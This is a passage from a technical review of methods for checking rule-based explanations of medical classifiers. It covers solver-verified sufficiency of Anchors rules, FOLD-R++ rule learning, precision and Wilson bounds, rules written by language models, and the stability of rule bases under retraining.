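The loan rules did well, probably because very few values determine that model's label. After correction, they had 1.4 conditions on average, barely more than Anchors' 1.3. In the German credit data, the average rose from 2.2 to 9.0, so a rule that guarantees the prediction can be much harder to read than the one it replaces.

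The same paper gives a toy example of an incorrect rule. A model for classifying animals classified a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explained this with four conditions, on hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad met all four, but the model classified it as an amphibian. The model also did not use hair or teeth. The corrected rule has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

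Defenders of sampling can reply that Anchors was designed to find rules that nearly always hold for cases similar to the one at hand, not to prove that they always hold. A rule that keeps the label for 95 percent of such cases meets that aim. The solver would still count a rule as incorrect if its only counterexample were one strange patient in a million. I think the reply is right that the table measures how many rules have a counterexample, not how often a rule fails. But if a rule is only meant to hold nearly always, a screen should not state that its conditions are enough for the label, because that can be false even when nearly all similar patients get the label.

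Explanations can still be insufficient when the other features stay close to their original values. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of neural networks that classify images, letting the pixels outside each explanation vary only within a limited distance of their original values. They compared Anchors and SIS, which both look for sufficient sets of features without proving them sufficient. Anchors gave sufficient explanations for 25 percent of handwritten digits, 3 percent of small photographs and 17 percent of traffic signs. The figures for SIS were 22, 0 and 6 percent. Images have far more features than a table of laboratory results, so these rates may not carry over to hybrid medical classifiers.

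### Ruling out impossible patients

A stronger objection is that many counterexamples describe people who could not exist. A solver treats every combination of values as possible unless constraints exclude some of them, so it might reject a rule because of a pregnant man or a patient whose lowest blood pressure is above the highest. Marques-Silva acknowledges this criticism of the Anchors results.

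The remedy is to add background knowledge, a set of constraints that every real patient satisfies. The definition then requires the label to stay the same only for patients who meet those constraints. In the three-feature model, suppose we add the constraint that high creatinine is never the only finding. This removes the last row of the table, and "high creatinine" becomes a sufficient explanation, although neither the model nor the rule has changed.

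Yu and colleagues measured the effect on 62 versions of 24 public datasets. They extracted the constraints automatically, by looking for if-then rules about the features that had no exceptions in the training data. In their income data, for example, every husband is married. They then checked the same Anchors explanations with and without these constraints:

| Model explained | Correct without constraints | Correct with constraints |
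|---|---|---|
| Decision lists | 24.0% | 73.9% |
| Boosted trees | 13.9% | 73.0% |
| Simplified neural networks | 6.6% | 70.1% |

Most of the apparent failures thus depended on combinations that never occurred in the training data. Over a quarter of the explanations still failed.

The higher figures are reliable only if the constraints are correct, though. A combination missing from a few hundred records may be rare rather than impossible. High creatinine with no other finding is to be expected in a muscular or dehydrated person with healthy kidneys, so the constraint in the toy example would exclude real patients for whom the explanation fails.

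Yu and colleagues extracted roughly 2,000 constraints per dataset, which held for about 99 percent of new cases on average. If each fails for 0.9 percent of new cases, the average new case breaks about 18 of them, although a few unusual cases may account for most of the failures. The true share of correct explanations therefore probably lies between the two columns.

Bad constraints can also produce absurd reasons, as Yu and colleagues show with the three-feature model. If everyone with normal haemoglobin in the data happens to have both other findings, "normal haemoglobin" alone is a sufficient explanation for "kidney disease". Their method can list the constraints an explanation relied on, which lets a person reject this one.

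For a medical classifier, it seems safer to work from the counterexamples. The solver produces one, and a clinician judges whether such a patient could exist. If so, the rule needs another condition. If not, the evaluator adds a constraint that excludes that combination of feature values and runs the search again.

### Conditions that a decision tree does not need

Decision trees tend to have the opposite fault. A patient's path from the top of the tree to a label is always sufficient for that label, but it often includes tests that made no difference. Suppose a tree should predict disease if any of three findings is present. It has to test them in some order, so the path for a patient with only the last finding also includes the absence of the first two, even though the third finding alone is sufficient. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy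 in Decision Trees* that every tree that computes this function correctly has a path with unnecessary tests, however many findings there are.

Trees learned from real data also had unnecessary conditions. Interpretable AI is a tool designed to produce trees that people can understand. When its trees were limited to six levels, 32.1 percent of their paths, on average, had at least one unnecessary feature. The figure was 36 percent for a cancer dataset, 36 and 31 percent for two heart disease datasets, and 25 percent for a thyroid dataset. With a second tool, ITI, the average was 46.9 percent. One ITI tree for thyroid disease had a path of length 40 for which five or six conditions were enough for the prediction.

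Published examples had the same problem, including trees that other researchers had optimised to be small. In a tree from a medical application, 65 percent of the 20 paths contained at least one unnecessary condition.

A doctor who doubts the value in an unnecessary condition may wrongly discard the prediction, even though the extra condition does not make the reason false. Removing such conditions is quick, taking Izza and colleagues less than a third of a second per tree on average.

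This shortcut works only for the tree. Trimming a rule from Doctor XAI gives a minimal reason for its imitation tree's label, but the neural network may give a different label to a patient who meets every remaining condition.

### What the check costs

Checking one explanation for Ignatiev and colleagues' XGBoost models took 0.05 to 1.33 seconds on average, depending on the dataset. Repairing one took up to 8.3 seconds on average, or up to 63 seconds when they wanted the shortest possible reason and not just a minimal one. At these speeds, an evaluator could check every explanation in a typical hospital dataset.

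Neural networks take much longer to check. The difficulty of each search can grow very quickly with network size, and finding a minimal explanation takes about one search per input. Bassan and colleagues needed an average of 208 seconds per image for handwritten digits and 23,504 seconds, about six and a half hours, for traffic signs. Anchors took about half a second or less on the same images.

Bassan and colleagues' own method reduces computing time by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network outputs a range that is certain to contain the original network's output, so an explanation that is sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original. If the check on the small network is inconclusive, the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. This cut the average time to 122 seconds for digits and just under three hours for traffic signs. Bassan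 and colleagues acknowledge that the method still cannot handle the most advanced networks.

The resulting explanations are also hard to read. Stopping the search on digit images after 100 seconds still left an average of 204 pixels in each explanation. In a hybrid where a network detects findings and rules infer the diagnosis, an evaluator can avoid much of this computation by checking only which findings are enough for the diagnosis. That search covers a short list of findings, but the evaluator has to assume that the network detected them correctly.

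## Measuring the quality of the rules

An evaluator has to compare a rule's labels with patients' true diagnoses to find out how often the rule is right. A rule can set a label, and its conditions can be enough for that label, even if the label is wrong for a third of the patients who meet them. A rule that a program picked out of thousands of candidates also needs stricter testing than one that a doctor took from a guideline.

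### How FOLD-R++ learns a rule

Wielinga and Heyninck's hybrid gets its rules from FOLD-R++, an algorithm by Wang and Gupta that builds each rule one condition at a time. In an invented group of 100 patients, 50 have kidney disease and 50 do not. To learn rules for "disease", the algorithm uses the sick patients as positive examples and the healthy ones as negative examples.

1. It lists candidate conditions. For a number such as creatinine, it tries "at most" and "above" with every value in the data. For a category, it tries "equal to" and "not equal to".
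2. It scores each candidate by information gain, which measures how well the condition separates sick from healthy. "Creatinine above 1.2" holds for 40 sick and 5 healthy patients and scores −0.60. "Albumin in urine" holds for 30 sick and 4 healthy patients and scores −0.76. A perfect condition would score 0, so creatinine wins.
3. It sets aside everyone who fails the condition and looks for a second condition among the other 45. It stops adding conditions once the healthy patients number no more than a set fraction of the sick ones. This fraction is the ratio parameter, which Wang and Gupta set at 0.5. Here the limit is 20 healthy patients, so with only 5 left the algorithm stops at once.
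4. It swaps the two groups to learn exceptions. The 5 healthy patients become the positive examples, the 40 sick ones become the negative examples, and the whole procedure starts again. Suppose 4 of the 5 were dehydrated and only one of the 40 was. "Dehydrated" becomes an exception.
5. It swaps again. One dehydrated woman with kidney disease is now the only positive example, against 4 healthy patients. If she is older than all of them, an age condition separates her perfectly and becomes an exception to the exception.
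6. It removes the 40 sick patients that the finished rule covers and learns another rule for the remaining 10.

The score in step 2 comes from four counts: sick patients who meet the condition (tp), healthy patients who meet it (fp), healthy patients who do not (tn), and sick patients who do not (fn).

gain = [F(tp, fp) + F(fp, tp) + F(tn, fn) + F(fn, tn)] ÷ (number of patients)

F(a, b) stands for a × log₂(a ÷ (a + b)), or 0 if a is 0. The algorithm rejects any condition that would misclassify more patients than it classifies correctly.

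The first rule for the invented patients looks like this:

```
kidney disease if creatinine > 1.2 and not ab2
ab2 holds if dehydrated and not ab1
ab1 holds if age > 70
```

The last line is based on one woman. The ratio limits how deep the exceptions can go, since at 0.5 each level has at most half as many patients to account for as the level above, but it doesn't set a minimum number of patients. It also makes rule bases much shorter. On census data about income, Wang and Gupta got hundreds of rules with the ratio at 0 and 13 at 0.5.

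The algorithm is also greedy: it takes the best next condition and never reconsiders it, so it can miss a better combination. If the search runs out of useful conditions before it reaches the ratio, the algorithm keeps the rule as it stands and learns no exceptions for it, however many healthy patients the rule still covers (Wang and Gupta, 2022, on *FOLD-TR*, a variant for ranking items).

### Four measures for one rule

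Suppose a rule for "disease" covers n of N patients and is right about k of them. The base rate is the share of all N patients who have the disease. The usual measures are:

- coverage = n ÷ N
- precision = k ÷ n
- lift = precision ÷ base rate
- weighted relative accuracy = coverage × (precision − base rate)

*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) notes that rule learners often call precision "confidence", which is easy to confuse with the confidence of a statistical model. *Peripheral Nervous System Responses to Food Stimuli* (2024) explains lift as how many times more common the predicted label is among the cases a rule covers than in the whole dataset. Weighted relative accuracy, as defined in *Expert-Guided Subgroup Discovery* (2011), rewards a rule both for covering many patients and for classifying them correctly.

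Here are three invented rules for 400 patients, half of whom have the disease:

| Rule | Right / covered | Coverage | Precision | Lift | Weighted relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 12 / 12 | 3% | 100% | 2.00 | 0.015 |
| Medium | 110 / 120 | 30% | 92% | 1.83 | 0.125 |
| Broad | 185 / 300 | 75% | 62% | 1.23 | 0.088 |

The narrow rule ranks first by precision and lift but last by weighted relative accuracy, behind a rule that is wrong about 115 people. Weighted relative accuracy is therefore useful for searching a dataset for patterns, but a poor guide to whether a doctor should believe the reason shown on the screen. For that purpose, precision matters most, and coverage shows how much evidence supports the precision figure. *Accelerating System-Level Debug Using Rule Learning and Subgroup Discovery Techniques* (2022) points out that precision and coverage together determine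 all the other counts for a given dataset, so readers can calculate the rest if a paper reports both and the base rate.

Precision also changes with the base rate, which is often 50 percent in research datasets but rarely in clinics. The medium rule covers 110 of the 200 sick patients and 10 of the 200 healthy ones, or 55 and 5 percent. Suppose a general clinic sees 2,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. If those percentages stay the same, the rule will cover 55 sick and 95 healthy people, and its precision will fall from 92 to 37 percent.

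### Allowing for small numbers

The narrow rule has made no mistakes, but it has had only 12 chances to make one. The Wilson interval gives a range of values for the true precision that are reasonably compatible with the data. With p for the observed precision and z = 1.96 for a 95 percent interval, its lower bound is

[p + z²/2n − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ [1 + z²/n].

The lower bound is about 0.76 for the narrow rule, which was right in 12 of 12 cases, and about 0.85 for the medium rule, which was right in 110 of 120. The medium rule therefore has the higher lower bound despite its ten mistakes. The narrow rule may still be more precise, since its interval runs from 0.76 to 1.00 and the medium rule's from 0.85 to 0.95, but there isn't enough data to tell.

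For a rule that has classified all n of its patients correctly, the lower bound simplifies to n ÷ (n + 3.84). This bound is 0.21 with one patient and reaches 0.95 with 73.

McGinness and Baumgartner (2024), in *CON-FOLD*, built a related correction into the learning algorithm. They started from the version of FOLD-R++ that Wang, Shakerin and Gupta (2022), in *FOLD-RM*, had extended to more than two labels. Their concern was that a rule looks definitive even when it is right only most of the time, so CON-FOLD prints a score next to each rule. The score is the midpoint of a Wilson interval with z = 3, which works out as

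score = (k + 4.5) ÷ (n + 9).

The narrow rule gets 0.79 and the medium rule 0.89. A rule that covers only one patient and classifies that patient correctly gets 0.55. The midpoint is a cautious estimate, not a lower bound, so the true precision may well be below it. The score applies to the whole rule, and the exceptions inside it have no separate scores.

CON-FOLD uses the scores to shorten the rule base. It removes each exception in turn, recalculates the score, and drops the exception for good if the score hardly changes. It can also drop whole rules that score below a limit. In one experiment McGinness and Baumgartner set that limit at 0.65, which a flawless rule passes only if it covers at least four training examples. In their tests on the Ecoli data, light pruning of whole rules and moderate pruning of exceptions gave the best accuracy, and heavy pruning lowered it considerably.

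They also propose checking the scores against new cases. Each prediction receives 1 − (score − outcome)² points, where the outcome is 1 if the label was right and 0 if it was wrong. A rule with a score of 0.9 gets 0.99 points when it is right and 0.19 when it is wrong, so exaggerated scores lower the average. If every score is 1, the average equals ordinary accuracy.

### Why training figures are too high

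A Wilson interval is valid for a rule chosen before looking at the patient data. But FOLD-R++ selects conditions because they work well on the training patients, and some of them do so by luck.

Testing many rules can make a useless one look perfect. Suppose half of all patients have the disease, and a program tries 4,000 rules that have nothing to do with it, each covering 12 patients. The chance that a particular rule is right about all 12 is 1 in 4,096, and the chance that at least one of the 4,000 is right about all 12 is about 62 percent. That rule would have a training precision of 100 percent and a Wilson lower bound of 0.76, but on new patients it would be right half the time.

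FOLD-R++ can easily have 4,000 candidates to consider when it chooses its first condition. A measurement with 100 different values gives it up to 200 conditions, so 20 such measurements give up to 4,000. Many of these are nearly the same condition (creatinine above 1.2 and above 1.3, say), so they don't offer 4,000 separate chances of a lucky match. An evaluator should still ask how many candidates the search went through, which authors seldom report. *Approximating Parameter Regions for Multistationarity and Multistability in Mass-Action Systems* (2026), which uses a similar rule search on models of chemical reactions, warns that a positive search score does not establish statistical significance. CON-FOLD's scores also come from the training examples, so they have the same problem, although the formula pulls the scores of small rules towards one half.

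The remedy is to measure precision on held-out patients, whom the algorithm never used, but small datasets leave very few of them. Wielinga and Heyninck's heart disease data has 303 patients, so a 20 percent test set has 61. A rule that covers 5 percent of patients will apply to about three of these, and even if it is right about all three, the lower bound on its precision is 0.44. Repeating the split ten times doesn't test that rule on more patients, because each training set produces somewhat different rules. If someone checks 30 rules on the held-out patients and shows clinicians only the best five, those five have again been chosen partly by luck and need to be tested on another set of patients.

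### The rule base as a whole

Even precise rules can make a poor rule base if they cover too few patients. If the medium rule were the only rule, 90 of the 200 sick patients would meet no rule. FOLD-R++ would label all 90 healthy, but the rule's precision of 92 percent would not reflect these errors. An evaluator should therefore report the share of patients whom no rule covers and how often their default label is correct. FOLD-RM leaves a case unlabelled if no rule applies, which makes these gaps visible.

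Overlap between rules can make a weak rule look strong. Suppose a second rule covers 50 patients and is right about 44 of them, a precision of 88 percent. If 40 of the 50 also meet the first rule, and 39 of those 40 have the disease, the second rule is right about only 5 of the 10 patients that it alone covers, a precision of 50 percent. This is a particular risk with FOLD-R++, because it learns each later rule from the sick patients that earlier rules did not cover, and these tend to be few and unusual.

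If the opposite-label check finds patients who meet rules for different labels, the evaluator should also check how often the prevailing label is correct. FOLD-R++ has rules for only one label, so conflicts appear in the exceptions to its rules instead.

The number of rules roughly indicates how readable a rule base is. Wang and Gupta's rule bases averaged 5 rules for kidney disease, about 12 for heart disease and 24 for autism screening. But these counts are a poor measure of how much a person has to read to follow one prediction. In the 13-rule income program, only five rules predict income, and the other eight define exceptions. To apply the first rule, which has a single condition about marriage, a reader must also work through five exceptions, some nested in others. The total number of conditions behind a typical prediction is a better measure.

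Some rules are so specific that they probably describe very few people. One of the income rules predicts a low income for someone who works in farming or fishing, is over 62 but not over 63, scores above 12 on the education scale and made a capital gain of more than 5,013 dollars.

A breast cancer exception from Wielinga and Heyninck looks similar. Their main rule labels a tumour malignant if the cells vary in size, and the exception blocks this label if, among other things, the clump thickness is not 7, the cell size grade is neither 6 nor 10, and the grade for chromatin (the material in the cell nucleus) is not 5. These are graded scales, so it makes no medical sense for the exception to hold at a thickness of 6 or 8 but fail at 7. More likely, the training data contained a malignant tumour or two with a thickness of 7, and the algorithm added the condition to stop the exception from applying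 to them. Wielinga and Heyninck acknowledge that heavy use of exceptions may overfit the training data. An evaluator can test this by deleting one exception at a time and checking whether the rule does worse on held-out patients.

### Accuracy on the cases that the rules decide

In a hybrid with a confidence threshold, the cases left to the rules are rarely typical. Among the 200 invented patients in the table of overrides, the rules had the correct label for 141 agreeing, 9 conflicting and 13 override cases, a standalone accuracy of 81.5 percent (163 of 200). The rules decided only the 20 override cases, and their accuracy on those was 65 percent (13 of 20).

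Whether the rules help depends on how they compare with the model on those cases:

change in accuracy = share of overrides × (rules' accuracy on them − model's accuracy on them)

Wielinga and Heyninck's breast cancer rules alone classified 94.4 percent of patients correctly. Adding them to the random forest lowered its accuracy from 96.4 to 95.5 percent, so where the rules overrode the forest's uncertain predictions, those predictions were correct more often than the rules were.

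Their kidney results show the opposite and are more surprising. The rules alone classified only 62 percent of patients correctly, but they raised the support vector machine's accuracy from 91.4 to 93.1 percent. Over ten runs of 80 test patients each, that is about 14 more correct labels out of 800.

The accuracy and F-score of the kidney rules imply that they correctly labelled about 60 percent of all patients as having kidney disease, but only about 2 percent as healthy. The support vector machine correctly labelled about 37 percent as healthy, so the rules seem to have put nearly everyone in the disease group. If most of the patients the support vector machine was unsure about did have the disease, such rules would do very well on the overrides even if they could not tell sick patients from healthy ones. To detect this, an evaluator needs separate override results for patients with and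 without the disease.

Wang and Gupta report 99 percent accuracy for FOLD-R++ on kidney data with the same number of patients. Wielinga and Heyninck do not discuss the gap between that result and theirs. A difference that large suggests an error somewhere between learning the rules and applying them, and somebody should find it before anyone relies on them.

The paper's measure of a rule's importance doesn't capture the rule's quality, because it counts only how often the rule corrected a mistake of the statistical model. A rule that corrected 5 labels and made 8 correct labels wrong would score 5. The paper doesn't report coverage or precision for individual rules.

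### Rules written by language models

Developers have recently begun using large language models to write the rules. These systems differ mainly in how much patient data goes into the rules, which affects what can go wrong.

In *A Proof-of-Concept for Explainable Disease Diagnosis Using Large Language Models*, Gemou and Lamprou (2025) used no patient data for this step. Their system, McCoy, uses a language model to translate medical texts into rules, which an answer set solver applies to a patient's symptoms. If the record is incomplete, the solver may assume extra symptoms, but as few as possible. It must always return at least one diagnosis.

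Gemou and Lamprou report 95 percent accuracy for chickenpox and 100 percent for pneumonia and the common cold, but they don't give the number of patients. These figures mean little unless we know how many people without each disease were also diagnosed with it, since a program that diagnosed everyone with chickenpox would be right about every chickenpox patient. Their example of the program's reasoning contains a plainly bad rule. The program infers a mild fever from a loss of appetite, then a high fever from the mild fever, and counts the high fever as evidence of chickenpox. Gemou and Lamprou had prompted the language model for rules linking one symptom to another. Measuring the precision of each link on real patients would have quickly exposed the problem, since many people lose their appetite without having a fever.

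In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Rules for Heart Disease Prediction*, Alaswad, Aljaddouh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the training part of the heart disease dataset, asked each model once for a short list of rules, and tested the lists unchanged on held-out patients. Claude's rules classified 80.3 percent of patients correctly and GPT-4o's 70.5 percent, compared with 90.2 percent for a random forest. One prompt without feedback is a weak test of what language models can do. The comparison also looks unreliable, because the published recall figures (the share of positive patients that a classifier finds) fit a test set with 33 positive patients for the rules but 29 for the other models, although the paper describes a single test set.

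Alaswad and colleagues report accuracy, precision, recall and F-score for each list as a whole, and nothing for individual rules. They do print the lists, so a reader can check them. GPT-4o's list has eight lines, and the first one that holds sets the label. The first line requires a maximum heart rate above 150, but the second gives the same label without that requirement, so the heart rate never matters. Patients whose chest pain code is 0 get label 0 whichever line they reach. The whole list comes down to this:

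```
label 1 if chest pain code > 0 and thal <= 2
label 1 if chest pain code > 0 and age < 56 and ST depression <= 2
label 0 otherwise
```

The lines about coloured vessels and angina during exercise therefore do not affect any label, even though Alaswad and colleagues list both among the features the rules mainly rely on.

The labels also look reversed. The paper defines 1 as heart disease, but the list gives label 0 to patients with chest pain code 0 who have coloured vessels or angina during exercise, and both findings normally point towards disease. The same goes for ST depression above 2, a change in the heart tracing that suggests a poor blood supply. The dataset was probably a recoded copy, since the original codebook has no thal value below 3. Swapped labels would not change the accuracy, because the rules were written and tested with the same labels, but a doctor who read one of these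 rules would conclude the opposite of what the data showed.

Case counts can correct a language model's proposals, as in the system that Fan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Reasoning with Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis*, describe. The language model proposes rules and scores them itself, and a rule enters the rule base if its average score is high enough. The system then counts how often each symptom occurs with and without each disease and calculates

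ratio = (cases with symptom and disease + 1) ÷ (cases with symptom but not disease + 1).

For a symptom found in 30 patients with the disease and 9 without it, the ratio is (30 + 1) ÷ (9 + 1), or 3.1. This ratio is another form of precision, so it too shifts with the disease's base rate. The system adds a symptom to a disease's rules if the ratio is high and enough patients have both the symptom and the disease. It can remove a symptom if the ratio is low and earlier corrections have reduced the symptom's weight to zero.

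Fan and colleagues don't publish these ratios, or coverage and precision for individual rules, although their system already has the counts needed to calculate them. They report how often the system ranked the correct disease first (57.2 percent on hospital records, against 53.3 percent for GPT-4o alone) or in the top three or five. They also had GPT-4o rate the explanations, which scored between 3.2 and 3.7 out of 4. These ratings show that a language model found the explanations convincing, but they don't measure how often the explanations are true. It is also unclear how many of the tested rules a language model wrote, since Fan and colleagues describe the rules as "manually curated" in their list of limitations.

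In *Medical Heuristic Learning*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) go furthest in revising the rules. Their language model receives statistical summaries of the training data and cut-offs suggested by medical knowledge, and writes the rules as a short program. It then makes small edits in response to the program's errors. The system keeps every valid version and uses a ranked list of validation criteria to choose the final one. Xu and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of leading statistical models, with the clearest advantages on small datasets and rare outcomes.

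A saved history lets an evaluator see which edit introduced a condition and what error prompted that edit. FOLD-R++ does not offer this. The history also shows how many versions were compared. If 50 versions were compared on the same validation patients, the best version's score on those patients is partly luck, so the evaluator has to measure its precision on patients who were not used to choose it.

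## Testing whether the rules survive retraining

A rule that is precise on new patients can be in the rule base only because of a handful of people in the training data. With slightly different records, the algorithm might have learned another rule that is right just as often. Evaluators check this by retraining on altered data and counting how many of the original rules are learned again.

Suppose a hospital retrains its kidney classifier every January. In December, the screen shows "creatinine above 1.2" as the reason for a man's label. In January, his blood results and label are unchanged, but the reason shown is "haemoglobin below 11". Both rules may be equally accurate, since chronic kidney disease tends to change both values. But a doctor who reads the creatinine rule might repeat that test, while one who reads the haemoglobin rule might look for causes of anaemia. If the reason depends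 on which other people happened to be in the training data, it is a poor basis for choosing between these follow-ups.

### Why equally accurate rule bases differ

FOLD-R++ is greedy, so if creatinine scores −0.60 and haemoglobin −0.61, swapping a few patients can change which condition it picks first. The exceptions and later rules depend on that first choice, so they can change too. Decision trees have the same weakness. *SIRUS* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work in which removing 2 to 3 percent of the training data could change a tree considerably.

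Lawless, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation*, print a clear example from criminal justice. They trained the same algorithm on two different splits of data about reoffending and got these rule bases, given here in simplified notation:

```
A: predict a new offence if
     risk flag and age <= 45
  or risk flag and age > 45 and not a misdemeanour
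     and earlier offences >= 4 and male

B: predict a new offence if
     risk flag and female
  or risk flag and age 25 to 45
     and earlier offences >= 10 and male
```

Rule bases A and B perform almost identically on their training and test data but share no rules. Both predict that a flagged woman of 30 will reoffend, A because of her age and B because of her sex. For a flagged man of 30 with two earlier offences, only A predicts a new offence. So rule bases with similar accuracy can give different predictions, as well as different reasons for the same prediction.

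### The resampling test

The test has four steps:

1. Draw several training sets from the same records, for example ten random samples of 80 percent.
2. Relearn the rule base from each one, with the same settings.
3. Decide which rules in different rule bases count as the same.
4. Calculate the similarity of every pair of rule bases and take the average. Ten rule bases give 45 pairs.

The usual measure of similarity is the Dice-Sorensen coefficient:

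similarity = 2 × (number of shared rules) ÷ (total number of rules in both rule bases)

If two rule bases have five and seven rules and share three, their Dice coefficient is 2 × 3 ÷ (5 + 7) = 0.5. It is 0 if they share nothing and 1 if they are identical. A common alternative, the Jaccard index, divides the number of shared rules by the number of distinct rules, which gives 3 ÷ 9, or 0.33, for the same pair. *MOSS* (Liu, 2025) ranked several rule-learning methods by four such measures and got nearly the same order each time. The values differ, however, so a stability figure is hard to interpret unless the report names the measure.

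The result also depends on how much the training sets overlap. Two random 80 percent samples share about four-fifths of their patients. In ten-fold cross-validation, which leaves out a different tenth of the data each time, any two training sets share eight-ninths. Bénard and colleagues define stability in terms of independent samples, but measure it by cross-validation because a second independent sample is rarely available. Their figures are therefore probably too high by their own definition. Margot and Luta (2020), in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*, split the training data into two halves with no cases in common. This test is stricter, but each rule base comes from only half the data.

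If the rules are extracted from a neural network, the evaluator has to retrain the network as well, because repeating only the extraction would miss any change in the network.

### When two rules count as the same

An exact comparison treats "creatinine above 1.2" and "creatinine above 1.25" as different rules, even if hardly any patient has a value in between. Tree-based methods often place a cut-off midway between two patients' values. Bénard and colleagues show that if the measurements are continuous, the stability of such methods is 0, however similar their rules look, because two independent samples practically never produce the same midpoint.

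Margot and Luta's q-stability score solves this by binning. It divides the sorted values of each measurement into q groups of equal size and replaces every cut-off with the number of the group it falls in. If q is 10 and the seventh group runs from 1.1 to 1.3, both creatinine rules become "above group 7" and count as the same rule. The score is then the Dice-Sorensen coefficient. The classifier itself keeps its original cut-offs.

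A small q makes quite different cut-offs match, and a large q separates similar ones. Cut-offs of 1.29 and 1.31 would also fall in different groups here, although they are closer together than 1.2 and 1.25. It is worth calculating the score for several values of q.

Stability scores from different studies are hard to compare. RIPPER, an older algorithm that, like FOLD-R++, learns one rule at a time and sets aside the cases that rule covers, scored a perfect 1.0 on all three classification datasets that Margot and Luta used, but between 0.04 and 0.84 on the 19 datasets of Bénard and colleagues. PART, another rule learner, also scored 1.0 on Margot and Luta's wine quality data, with rule bases roughly a hundred times as long as the simplest ones. This does not fit their suggestion that their classifiers were stable because they were not complex. Two such long lists, learned from separate halves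 of the data, would be unlikely to match completely, so these perfect scores need checking.

Before comparing default rules, the evaluator has to replace the name of each exception with its definition, because the exception ab2 in one rule base may have nothing to do with the ab2 in another.

Margot and Luta acknowledge that their score compares only how the rules are written. If two measurements carry the same information, rules about them look different but apply to the same people. They suggest comparing the cases that satisfy each rule instead. By that standard, the creatinine and haemoglobin rules might be almost the same, although a doctor would still follow them up differently.

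### Comparing rules, measurements and reasons

An evaluator can compare whole rules, the measurements that the rules use, or the reasons that the same person gets. The reoffending example shows how far the answers can diverge:

| What is compared | Question it answers | Similarity of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Would retraining produce the same written rule base? | 0 |
| Measurements used | Would the rules still depend on the same data? | 0.89 |
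| Reason for the same person | Would this person still get the same reason? | 0 |

Rule base A uses five variables and B uses four of those five, so the coefficient for measurements is 2 × 4 ÷ (5 + 4), or 0.89. That figure helps a hospital decide which tests have to be accurate. A committee that approves a rule base needs to know how similar the rules themselves are, because retraining could replace the ones it approved.

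For a clinician, the similarity of reasons matters most. To measure it, the evaluator sets aside patients who are in none of the training sets, runs every rule base on them, and counts how often two rule bases give the same patient the same label through the same rule. The similarity of the rules is not a substitute for this measurement. Suppose nine of ten rules never change, but 60 percent of patients are covered only by the tenth, which changes with every retraining. The Dice-Sorensen coefficient is 0.9, but most patients get a new reason each time.

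### The rules that Wielinga and Heyninck saved

Wielinga and Heyninck split each dataset randomly ten times, which would have been enough for a resampling test. FOLD-R++ will probably learn somewhat different rules from each split, so an evaluator would want to know how many of the ten training sets produced each rule in the paper.

But they saved only the rules from pairings with a significant gain in accuracy. Since the rules do not depend on the statistical model, this in effect selects datasets. If no model improved significantly on a dataset, none of its rules were saved. Rules that change a lot between splits are probably also worse at correcting a model's mistakes, so the missing rules may well be the less stable ones. A stability score based on the saved rules would then be too high.

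Chance can affect the selection too. Even if the rules had no effect, testing 20 pairings at the usual 5 percent level would produce one significant difference on average. Saving the rule base from every run would have avoided the selection with almost no extra effort.

### How SIRUS produces stable rules

Some algorithms are designed to produce stable rules. SIRUS, by Bénard and colleagues, allows cut-offs only at the boundaries between ten equal-sized groups of values. It then grows thousands of decision trees on random samples of the data, turns every branch into a rule, and counts how many trees contain each rule. It keeps the most frequent rules and removes those that repeat what more frequent ones express. Bénard and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, two sufficiently large independent samples will almost certainly give the same list.

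They compared SIRUS with other methods on 19 datasets. One covers heart disease in 303 patients and appears to be the dataset Wielinga and Heyninck used. The error in the table is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen healthy patient as more likely to be ill than a randomly chosen sick one.

| Method | Rules | Stability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIRUS | 20 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| RuleFit (weighted rules from many trees) | 23 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
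| BRL (a short ordered list of rules) | 4 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| RIPPER | 3 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| CART (a single decision tree) | 10 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Random forest | – | – | 0.10 |

About 14 of the 20 SIRUS rules therefore recur from one training set to the next, with no loss of accuracy compared with a random forest. On breast cancer data, however, BRL was more stable than SIRUS, scoring 0.78 against 0.70. The figures for the other methods also mix two versions of each model, because Bénard and colleagues binned the data when they measured stability but usually not when they measured accuracy and counted rules. They did not test FOLD-R++. RIPPER, the most similar method they tested, scored 0.35, which is a reason to expect unstable rules from FOLD-R++ until someone measures their stability.

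SIRUS averages all its rules to make a prediction, which is a drawback for explanations. In the SIRUS paper's example, seven rules predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic. For a woman travelling alone in second class on a £20 ticket, they give survival chances of 74, 56, 95, 50, 35, 64 and 72 percent, which average 64 percent. No single rule determines that figure, so showing only one rule on screen would be misleading.

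### Trading some stability for accuracy

SIRUS selects rules by how often they appear in the trees, not by how well they predict together. Liu's method, MOSS, uses both criteria. It starts with about 1,000 candidate rules from a random forest and their frequencies. It then chooses a fixed number of rules, say 15, to minimize error on the training data, while requiring their frequencies to add up to at least a set minimum. Lowering the minimum gives up some stability for accuracy, and a small reduction can improve accuracy a good deal.

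Liu tested MOSS on 30 datasets, with 15 rules for every method. The table shows averages over these datasets. The tasks were to predict numbers rather than labels, so accuracy is given as R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the rules account for. FIRE selects rules without regard to stability.

| Method | Stability | R² |
|---|---|---|
| SIRUS | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| MOSS, set for high stability | 0.56 | 0.64 |
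| FIRE | 0.29 | 0.64 |

MOSS was about as accurate as FIRE and almost twice as stable. Liu also describes SIRUS and MOSS as functionally identical in stability on 24 of the 30 datasets, because their scores were within one standard error. This overstates MOSS's stability, since SIRUS scored higher on 28 of the 30. Liu explains that MOSS could be adapted to classification, but these results are only indirect evidence about medical classifiers.

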